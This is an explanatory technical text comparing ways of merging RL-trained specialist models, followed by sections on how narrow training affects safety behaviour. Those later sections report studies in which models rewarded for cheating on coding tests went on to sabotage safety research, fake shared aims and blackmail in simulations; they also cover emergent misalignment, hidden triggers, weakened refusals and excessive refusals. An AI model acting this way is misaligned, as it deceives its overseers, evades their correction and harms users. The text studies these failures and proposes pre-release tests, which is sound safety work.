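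The typical failure of mixed RL is slow progress in some domains. NVIDIA used mixed RL for the first part of Nemotron 3 Ultra's RL training, on tasks ranging from terminal use to safety. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as the number of tasks grew, each domain contributed so few examples to a batch that its training signal became diluted. Mixed RL can also damage an ability that the main tests don't cover. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), mixed RL matched merging on ordinary tests with fewer GPU-hours, but the resulting model was much worse than the merged ones at judging whether the steps of a solution were correct.

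Sequential RL trains each domain in its own stage, starting from the previous stage's model. Each stage can use its own settings and answer length, which simplifies the engineering. But the stages can't run in parallel, and a later stage may undo gains from an earlier one. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that this rarely happened in its models and that later stages sometimes improved performance in earlier domains.

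Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, had less success when they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering. Mathematics accuracy fell during the last stage, and the final model achieved only 57% of a mathematics specialist's gain. They tried only one order, so another might have worked better. Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, report that NVIDIA added distillation for Nemotron-Cascade 2 to recover abilities lost during sequential RL.

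### Adding up the specialists' weight changes

Merging combines finished specialists without further training. It extends the averaging with a base model that can restore earlier abilities. If θ₀ is a weight in the shared starting model and θ_d is the same weight in the specialist for domain d, the merged weight is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\sum_d \alpha_d\,(\theta_d-\theta_0),$$

where α_d sets how much of each specialist's change to apply. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the starting model, 0.56 in the mathematics specialist and 0.47 in the code specialist. Averaging the two specialists means setting both values of α to ½, which gives 0.515. Applying both changes in full gives 0.53.

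The difference matters more with more specialists, because averaging three applies only a third of each one's weight changes. When Ma and colleagues averaged three specialists, the merged model kept 33% of their gains, while a sum with larger coefficients kept 86%. Adding larger shares can work if the changes don't cancel one another out. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, found that the weight changes from mathematics, science and code partly agreed in direction, while those from instruction following and tool use were nearly at right angles to the rest.

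The calculation takes minutes on a CPU, though testing different coefficients takes GPU time. When merging fails, it usually loses part of a specialist's gain. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, recovered 99% of the gains with an 8B model but only 87% with a 1.7B model. They also recovered more of the gains when the specialists had learned different kinds of task (97% on average over four models) than when all three had learned to act in interactive environments (88%).

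On one test of agents, *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no significant difference between merging two specialists and mixed RL. But every RL-trained model in the comparison scored between 12% and 16%, with wide margins of error, so the test could have missed a real difference.

### One student with several teachers

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) uses the specialists as teachers. As with a single teacher, the student learns from its own answers, but each prompt now goes to the specialist for its domain. The loss is

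$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MOPD}}=\sum_d w_d\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_d,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_d(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where 𝒟_d is the set of prompts for domain d, π_d is its specialist, w_d is the domain's weight and |y| is the length of the answer in tokens.

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The prompt is labeled "code", so the training system routes it to the code specialist. The student writes a function that sorts the list and returns the second-last entry without first removing duplicates. The specialist then computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in the student's answer.

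After `sorted(`, the student assigns a probability of 0.7 to `numbers` and 0.2 to `set`, which would remove the duplicates. The specialist teacher assigns them 0.1 and 0.8, and both models assign the remaining 0.1 to other tokens. The KL divergence at this position is 1.08 nats, and the update moves probability from `numbers` to `set`. The next prompt may be a mathematics problem, which goes to a different teacher.

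MOPD takes a lot of compute because the developer has to train every specialist first, then keep generating and scoring new answers throughout distillation. But separate teams can train the specialists in parallel, and a failed run affects only one domain.

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model trained as a student of twelve specialists, which covered reasoning, tool use, and preferences such as safety. Upstage compared the student's predictions with the teacher's over the whole vocabulary of 196,608 tokens and gave no extra reward for correct answers. This approach allowed Upstage to use one rollout per prompt instead of a group, but it removed a possible incentive for the student to surpass its teachers. The twelve specialists wouldn't all fit on the GPUs, so Upstage kept them in ordinary memory and loaded each one when needed. The report's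 main evaluation compares the finished model with other developers' models, so it doesn't show how much of each specialist's ability the student kept.

NVIDIA combined two of the routes for Nemotron 3 Ultra. After mixed RL, it trained more than ten specialists and distilled them in two rounds. Some second-round specialists started from the first-round student. The pre-distillation model also served as a teacher for areas that no specialist covered. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that, for a later model, some test scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined, so developers have to test checkpoints throughout this stage too.

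### How much of each specialist the student keeps

Ma and colleagues compared the routes using the same starting checkpoint and the same three domains. The table shows how much of each specialist's gain the combined model achieved.

| Route | Mathematics | Following instructions | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed RL | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Sequential RL | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
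| Merging, average | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Merging, larger coefficients | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| MOPD | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

MOPD had the highest average and the most even results. In ordinary scores, it led mixed RL by only 0.2 points in mathematics, 1.1 in instruction following and 1.6 in software engineering. Ma and colleagues ran the last two sets of tests just once.

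They also used MOPD for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. The student slightly beat its specialists on five of seven tests, including mathematics, code and tool use. It scored 2.2 points below them in instruction following and 0.8 points below in software engineering.

Wu and colleagues compared three of the routes on five domains with two Qwen3 models. The last column gives each route's total compute, including training any specialists, as a multiple of the compute used to train the five specialists.

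| Model | 4B, all tests | 4B, IFBench | 8B, all tests | 8B, IFBench | 8B, competition mathematics | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.0 | 30.3 | 42.0 | 25.9 | 16.8 | – |
| Five separate specialists | 63.9 | 49.0 | 53.8 | 42.8 | 39.6 | 1 |
| Merging | 63.7 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 37.0 | 42.4 | About 1 |
| Mixed RL | 62.3 | 39.8 | 54.6 | 37.9 | 46.5 | About 0.6 |
| MOPD | 63.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 42.8 | 39.1 | Just under 1.2 |

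The averages differ by at most 1.4 points, but the differences in individual domains are large. Merging and mixed RL lost much of the gain on IFBench, a test of following unusual instructions, while MOPD kept nearly all of it. In mathematics, the 8B model trained with mixed RL did much better than the specialist, probably because training on science and code problems also helped. MOPD did not have this advantage because its mathematics teacher had trained only on mathematics.

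None of the three routes increased the range of competition problems the model could solve. With 32 attempts per problem, the combined models did no better than the starting model.

### Teachers that the student can't follow

A stronger teacher can make MOPD work worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, and the student's mathematics average fell to 48.6, below its starting score of 50.0. With a version of the loss that compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, the average fell below 1. The larger model initially had a KL divergence from the student of 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist, so it gave low probabilities to much of the student's output without providing a complete alternative.

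Training specialists from the same starting model doesn't guarantee that they will combine well either. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained five specialists from one 4B model, some with RL and others with SFT. Plain MOPD scored 74.3 in finance, close to the RL-trained specialist's 75.0. But it raised the tool-use score only from 5.3 to 7.9, far below the SFT-trained specialist's 66.7. The student probably wrote too few useful tool calls for that teacher's feedback to help much.

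Kim and colleagues solved this by combining distillation with merging. They started the student from the average of the specialists' weights and tested it on each domain every 25 updates. If the student had no more than 60% of a specialist's gain in a domain, they added 0.3 times that specialist's weight change to the student. The tool-use score reached 69.3, and the student's average share of the specialists' gains rose from 43% to 87%. When they made all the same additions before distillation, the average share was 79%.

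### When long answers crowd out short ones

When Gao and colleagues applied plain MOPD to SmolLM3-3B, the student achieved only 36% of the specialists' combined gain, compared with 49% for mixed RL and 72% for merging. Instruction following did worst. It made up 20% of the prompts but only 1% of the tokens in the loss, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, while mathematics and code answers averaged about 10,500.

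This imbalance depends on how the training software averages the loss. Gao and colleagues averaged over all tokens in a batch, so one long answer counted as much as 25 short ones. The loss shown above averages within each answer first, which may partly explain why Ma and colleagues got more balanced results.

Conflicting advice from the teachers didn't seem to be the main problem. The three specialists' probabilities for a token differed by more than a factor of 2.7 in only 0.6% of cases, and leaving out the tokens where they disagreed most lowered the scores. Gao and colleagues therefore changed how much each domain counted:

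- They weighted the tokens so that each domain contributed a third of the total. An instruction-following token then counted about 48 times as much as one from mathematics or code.
- They shifted some weight towards domains where the student still differed most from its teacher. In a run that did the opposite, training collapsed after 74 steps.
- When they used one batch of rollouts for several updates, they recalculated the student's probabilities before each update, so that the feedback applied to the current student.

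The average score rose from 28.1 to 31.2, which is 83% of the specialists' gain. But the final run also used larger batches of rollouts and four updates per batch, and plain MOPD scored 29.3 with those settings. The three changes to MOPD therefore account for about 2 points of the increase.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested the same specialists in *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*. Plain MOPD and Gao and colleagues' version both scored 31.4, and merging alone scored 31.5. The benefit of rebalancing therefore seems to depend heavily on the rest of the training setup.

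Yang and colleagues also questioned the second change, because a student can differ from its teacher and perform just as well. In their run, the student's estimated success rate in mathematics equalled or exceeded the teacher's in 170 of 200 steps, yet the two models' token probabilities differed. Their method starts from the merged model and sets each domain's weight by comparing the student's success rate with the teacher's. The weight falls as the student's rate approaches the teacher's and rises if the student's rate drops below its earlier best.

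| Model | Mathematics | Code | Following instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged starting point | 23.5 | 23.3 | 47.7 | 31.5 |
| After 200 steps of weighted MOPD | 25.0 | 22.2 | 49.5 | 32.2 |

Code performance declined even though code received the largest share of the weighted tokens, about 40%. The merged model was already better at code than the code specialist, so imitating that specialist more closely may have made it worse. Giving a weak domain more weight helps only if its teacher still outperforms the merged model in that domain.

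### Ordinary SFT as a cheaper alternative

In October 2026, Xie and colleagues argued that much of MOPD's reported advantage comes from comparisons with poorly tuned SFT. They trained four models of 1.7B to 8B parameters on the successful answers of RL-trained specialists, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. One group of specialists covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and the other covered three interactive tasks, including household chores in a simulator and online shopping. The table gives results for the 8B model, except for the change on other tests, which is averaged over all four models.

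| Method | Gain kept, mixed abilities | Gain kept, interactive tasks | Change on other tests | Training GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 98.2% | 99.0% | −3.6 | 26 and 18 |
| MOPD | 97.9% | 99.3% | −2.5 | 383 and 416 |
| Merging | 98.9% | 99.0% | −2.7 | None |
| Mixed RL | 102.3% | 100.3% | −1.1 | – |

SFT kept as much of the specialists' gain as MOPD while using about 1/23 to 1/15 of the training compute. These figures exclude the compute used to generate the specialists' answers, but a developer only has to generate them once and can then reuse them. Removing failed answers raised the share of the gain that SFT kept by about 7 percentage points but barely affected MOPD. Changing the learning rate alone shifted SFT's validation score by up to 11 points.

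Xie and colleagues also reran four published comparisons. With the specialists from Gao and colleagues, their first SFT run scored 23.8, and tuning and filtering raised this to 32.1, close to the 32.6 from on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation still led by two to three points in two of the other comparisons. In three of the four, they tuned the methods on the same tests they reported, so those scores may be a little too high.

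SFT had a clearer disadvantage when the teachers were larger than the student. With 8B specialists and a 1.7B student, SFT kept 99% of the gain on the interactive tasks but lost 14.8 points on other tests. MOPD kept only 73% of the gain, but its on-policy data gave clearly better protection on the other tests, where it lost 3.3 points.

Tuning may also partly explain Ma and colleagues' much worse SFT result in software engineering. But their tasks involved up to 50 rounds of interaction, and Xie and colleagues didn't test anything comparable on a model of that size. Developers are also divided over which method to use. Xie and colleagues list GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 as models built with MOPD, and MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash as models built with SFT on specialists' answers.

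### Counting compute and choosing a route

The comparisons by Ma, Wu and Xie and their colleagues don't give the routes equal compute. Xie and colleagues trained SFT and MOPD for the same number of passes through the prompts, which took far more compute with MOPD. Ma and colleagues report that MOPD needed only 25,000 to 30,000 examples to approach the specialists in two domains, while mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain. But each specialist had already trained on at least 150,000 examples, so the complete MOPD route used more training than mixed RL. Comparisons between versions of MOPD come closest to equal compute. Examples are Yang and colleagues' 200-step runs from different starting points and Gao and colleagues' rerun of plain MOPD with larger batches.

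A developer with no specialists can reasonably start with mixed RL and increase the share of any domain that falls behind. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, mixed RL used the fewest resources from start to finish. If specialists already exist, merging them is worth trying first because it takes little work. Instruction following needs a separate test, since it suffered most in several of these experiments and an average score can easily hide the loss.

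If the merged model doesn't perform well enough, the next step is SFT on the specialists' successful answers, with a proper search for the learning rate. MOPD is worth the extra resources if SFT damages other abilities too much, especially when the teachers are larger than the student. MOPD can start from the merged model, and the developer should keep that model for comparison in case distillation reduces performance in a domain.

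## Effects of narrow training on safety behavior

Training a model for one task can make it less safe. The model may forget safe behavior it learned earlier, such as refusing to help with fraud. Remedies for forgetting, such as lower learning rates and replay, are a natural first thing to try for this problem. The model may also apply what it learned far outside the setting its developers intended. This is a form of transfer, and it can happen even if the model has forgotten nothing.

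### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned two chat models for one epoch on public instruction datasets, then gave them 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of answers that received a 5, the most harmful score.

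| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct (images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The damage was uneven. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others in both models.

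The problem isn't limited to these older models. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, even the best SFT run on bar-exam questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal score by 12 points. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the network that steers harmful requests towards refusal. This would also explain why developers can often recover the refusals.

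### Does RL preserve refusals better?

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song et al., 2025) used five sets of harmful prompts to compare models before and after training on mathematics or code. On average, the share of harmful answers rose by about 25 percentage points after SFT and fell by about 3 after RLVR. But the SFT average covers only two published models, both trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the fairest comparison is with the one RL run that started from the same model.

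| Harmful prompts | Before training | RL | SFT (OpenThinker) | SFT (s1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed topics (1,000 prompts) | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 50.3% |
| Hate speech (178) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| Physical safety (100) | 16% | 14% | 35% | 29% |
| Harmful questions (100) | 10% | 12% | 33% | 45% |

RL clearly did less damage to safety here, but harmful answers to the largest prompt set still became more common in four of the six RL-trained models, by 0.6 to 5.8 points. The two that improved both started from a mathematics model that had answered 63% of those prompts harmfully, so they had few safeguards to lose.

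Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for RL's advantage. As before, RL with a KL penalty of strength β ideally multiplies the probability of an answer with reward r by w = e^{r/β}. If s is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, the share of safe answers changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where the covariance and the average on the right use the old model's probabilities. Suppose 80% of a model's answers to a prompt are safe and half of its answers earn the reward. If the rewarded answers are also 80% safe, RL leaves the share unchanged. If only 70% of them are safe, the share falls towards 70% as the penalty weakens.

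However, the formula treats each prompt separately and leaves out the parameters that prompts share. A mathematics training run never samples answers to harmful requests, so any change in those answers comes through the shared parameters.

RL can also weaken safe behavior when the reward favors something else. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) trained a model to handle prescription refill requests, first with SFT on a safety procedure and then with GRPO.

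| Stage | Score on all cases | Score on high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.386 | 0.151 |
| After SFT | 0.318 | 0.195 |
| After SFT and GRPO | 0.431 | 0.032 |

SFT taught the model to ask more questions, which helped in high-risk cases but wasted time in harmless ones. After GRPO, the model asked fewer questions, and its overall score rose to its highest level while its high-risk score fell below the untrained model's. A GRPO variant with different credit assignment still scored 0.205 on high-risk cases at an early checkpoint but finished at 0.043, so a test at that checkpoint would have been falsely reassuring.

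### Learning rates and added safety examples

Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers. The runs with the best retention in Joshi and colleagues' experiments also used small batches, but with low learning rates, so small batches alone probably offer no protection.

Adding safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) helped only partly. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 of them into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. *AsFT* (2025) reports that two defences based on added safety data worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates. Its own method, which restrains updates that would move the weights out of a safe region, worked over a wider range. In tests on a 3B model, *Learning to Stay Safe*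 (2026) likewise found that adaptive regularization kept harmful answers rare at learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

How well safe behavior survives later training also depends on the form of the safety examples. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones paired with various kinds of safe answer, then on 10,000 more harmless instructions. Safe behavior lasted better when the safety training covered a longer stretch of the answer, presumably because later training can more easily undo a refusal that depends on its first few words.

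Too much safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), ordinary safety SFT lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's compliance rate from 94.4% to 81.6% on harmless requests that sound dangerous. A developer who measures only refusals could mistake this drop for an improvement in safety.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for security flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

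*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers in that experiment were misaligned, rising to 65% when the questions were worded like a coding task. In a control, training on secure answers to the same requests caused no broad misalignment, so programming data alone was not the cause. In the original tests, training on the same insecure code also caused no broad misalignment when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The model's wider behavior therefore seemed to depend on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

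In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to get money by suggesting a bank robbery. Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice, and reviewers are less likely to notice subtle errors.

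RL produced the same effect when a grader rewarded wrong answers. Training on a model's own outputs therefore gives little protection if the reward favors bad behavior.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues found ten internal features of GPT-4o that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

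One explanation for how narrow training affects safety behavior is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. If the new data contain bad advice, acting like a malicious or sarcastic character makes that advice more probable, so training can lower the loss by strengthening that character, including its other habits.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. A search of a million web documents for text related to these features found recurring stories about villains and domination. That fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that removing such stories from pretraining would prevent emergent misalignment.

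*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead describes the effect as an erosion of earlier alignment. Erosion can't be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues saw about as much misalignment after SFT in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as in one that had. With RL, however, models without safety training became considerably more misaligned than models with it, so earlier alignment may still offer some resistance.

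### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

The first attempts at repair looked successful. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and after 35 small updates only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. But the model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, which suggests that health advice suppressed the broader misalignment without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

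Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat data. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. They then asked the same questions with a harmless instruction that resembled the training data, which was to format the answer as a Python string. The rate rose to 25.0%, and to 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code.

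Further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat did better. The rate with the Python instruction fell to 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

The educational control also caused more misalignment than first appeared. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing class materials, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. At least in GPT-4.1, the purpose stated in the training prompt limited where the misalignment appeared but did not remove it.

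### Reward hacking that spreads

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with RL on coding tasks that allowed such cheating. Models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, tried to sabotage safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. After conventional safety training on chat prompts, the misalignment no longer appeared in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

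Inoculation prompting worked better. The developer changes the training prompt to tell the model that the hack is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer suggests a generally malicious character. Anthropic reported that this reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and told the model about possible hacks. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time, and they had become more willing to blackmail someone or frame a colleague in simulated scenarios. Models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated just as much, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never cheated.

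Jose and Stastny also tried to convey the same message to the model before RL, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. In interviews, the model endorsed this view even when challenged. But after RL, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated opinion of a behavior is therefore poor evidence of how training on that behavior will change the model.

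Not all the evidence supports inoculation. In an open replication at the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) saw no measurable benefit. They agree that their inoculation results are hard to interpret, because misalignment was rare on most of their tests and the error bars were wide. Results from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI on cheating in real coding tasks fall in between, with more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

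Inoculation can also turn the training prompt into a trigger for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues used SFT to train GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they reused this prompt with unrelated questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if the training examples came from another model, and 11.6% if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training examples lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Anthropic's RL was presumably on-policy and included reasoning, which may explain some of its better results, but Dubiński and colleagues didn't test RL.

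### A model built to fail outside its training tasks

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a model designed so that success in training would lead to failure elsewhere. The researchers gave the same multiple-choice science questions six labels, A to F, to stand for six types of task. They used SFT to teach a small Gemma model 20 policies, one for each set of three labels. The policy "ADF", for example, answers correctly on A, D and F and refuses on B, C and E. Each answer begins with the name of its policy, so the researchers could see which one the model was using.

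After SFT, the model chose among the policies roughly at random. Barzdukas and colleagues then applied RL to questions labelled A, D or F, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels but fell to 0 on B, C and E, although the questions were the same.

A simplified version of the mathematics explains why. If policy i has probability wᵢ and average reward rᵢ, and R̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture, training changes the policy's score ηᵢ, from which the model computes its probability, at the rate

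$$\dot{\eta}_i=w_i\,(r_i-\bar R).$$

Suppose every policy is right 60% of the time when it answers. On the three training labels, ADF earns 0.6 on average. Nine policies cover two of the labels and earn 0.4, nine cover one and earn 0.2, and BCE earns nothing. The average across all policies starts at 0.3, so policies that cover two labels become more common at first. Once the average passes 0.4, they decline too, and eventually only ADF is left.

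In a second version, the labels were years and each policy refused questions from after its cutoff. RL on 2025 questions made the 2025 cutoff dominant, and RL on 2026 questions then did the same for the 2026 cutoff. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at 0, so regular retraining on recent tasks still left the model refusing questions from the following year.

This experiment shows that a model can do well on its training tasks and fail completely on others that need the same ability. It doesn't show that ordinary models contain such policies, or how often RL would select one. Barzdukas and colleagues built in the refusals, marked each type of task with an obvious label, and included no policy that answered every type of task. Such a policy would have earned the same reward as ADF, and in the simplified mathematical analysis, whichever of the two started out more common would have increased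 its lead. A developer can't tell from the training reward alone which of the two the model has learned.

The effect persisted through several changes, including larger models and two real datasets in place of labels, but the researchers found it hard to combine these changes in one experiment. The Python-string results are better evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can make behavior depend on context, though those models also learned from deliberately bad data.

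### Checks before release

Most of these failures did not show up in the score on the trained task. A developer should run the following tests on the model before and after each training stage, including RL, with the system prompt and chat template that it will have in deployment.

1. Test harmful requests and report the results by category. Include harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch excessive refusals.
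2. Score high-risk cases separately from routine ones, and don't let a higher overall average excuse a decline.
3. Ask unrelated questions in an ordinary format and again in the format of the training data. If the developer used an inoculation prompt, test that prompt, similar ones and ones that say the opposite.
4. Test the model as an agent with tools as well as in conversation.
5. Read a sample of the highest-reward rollouts for signs of cheating. If there are any, repair the tests and retrain, since a model that never learns to cheat has no such lesson to spread.
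6. Hold some types of task out of training altogether, and change labels, dates and other cues that could tell the model which type it is facing.

Detecting rare failures takes many samples. If a model gives misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, as the repaired GPT-4o did, a test of 100 independent answers would find none about two thirds of the time. A tester would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Developers also can't list every context that might trigger a failure, so they should keep the training data and prompts on record. If a problem appears after release, those records are the best guide to which contexts to test next.
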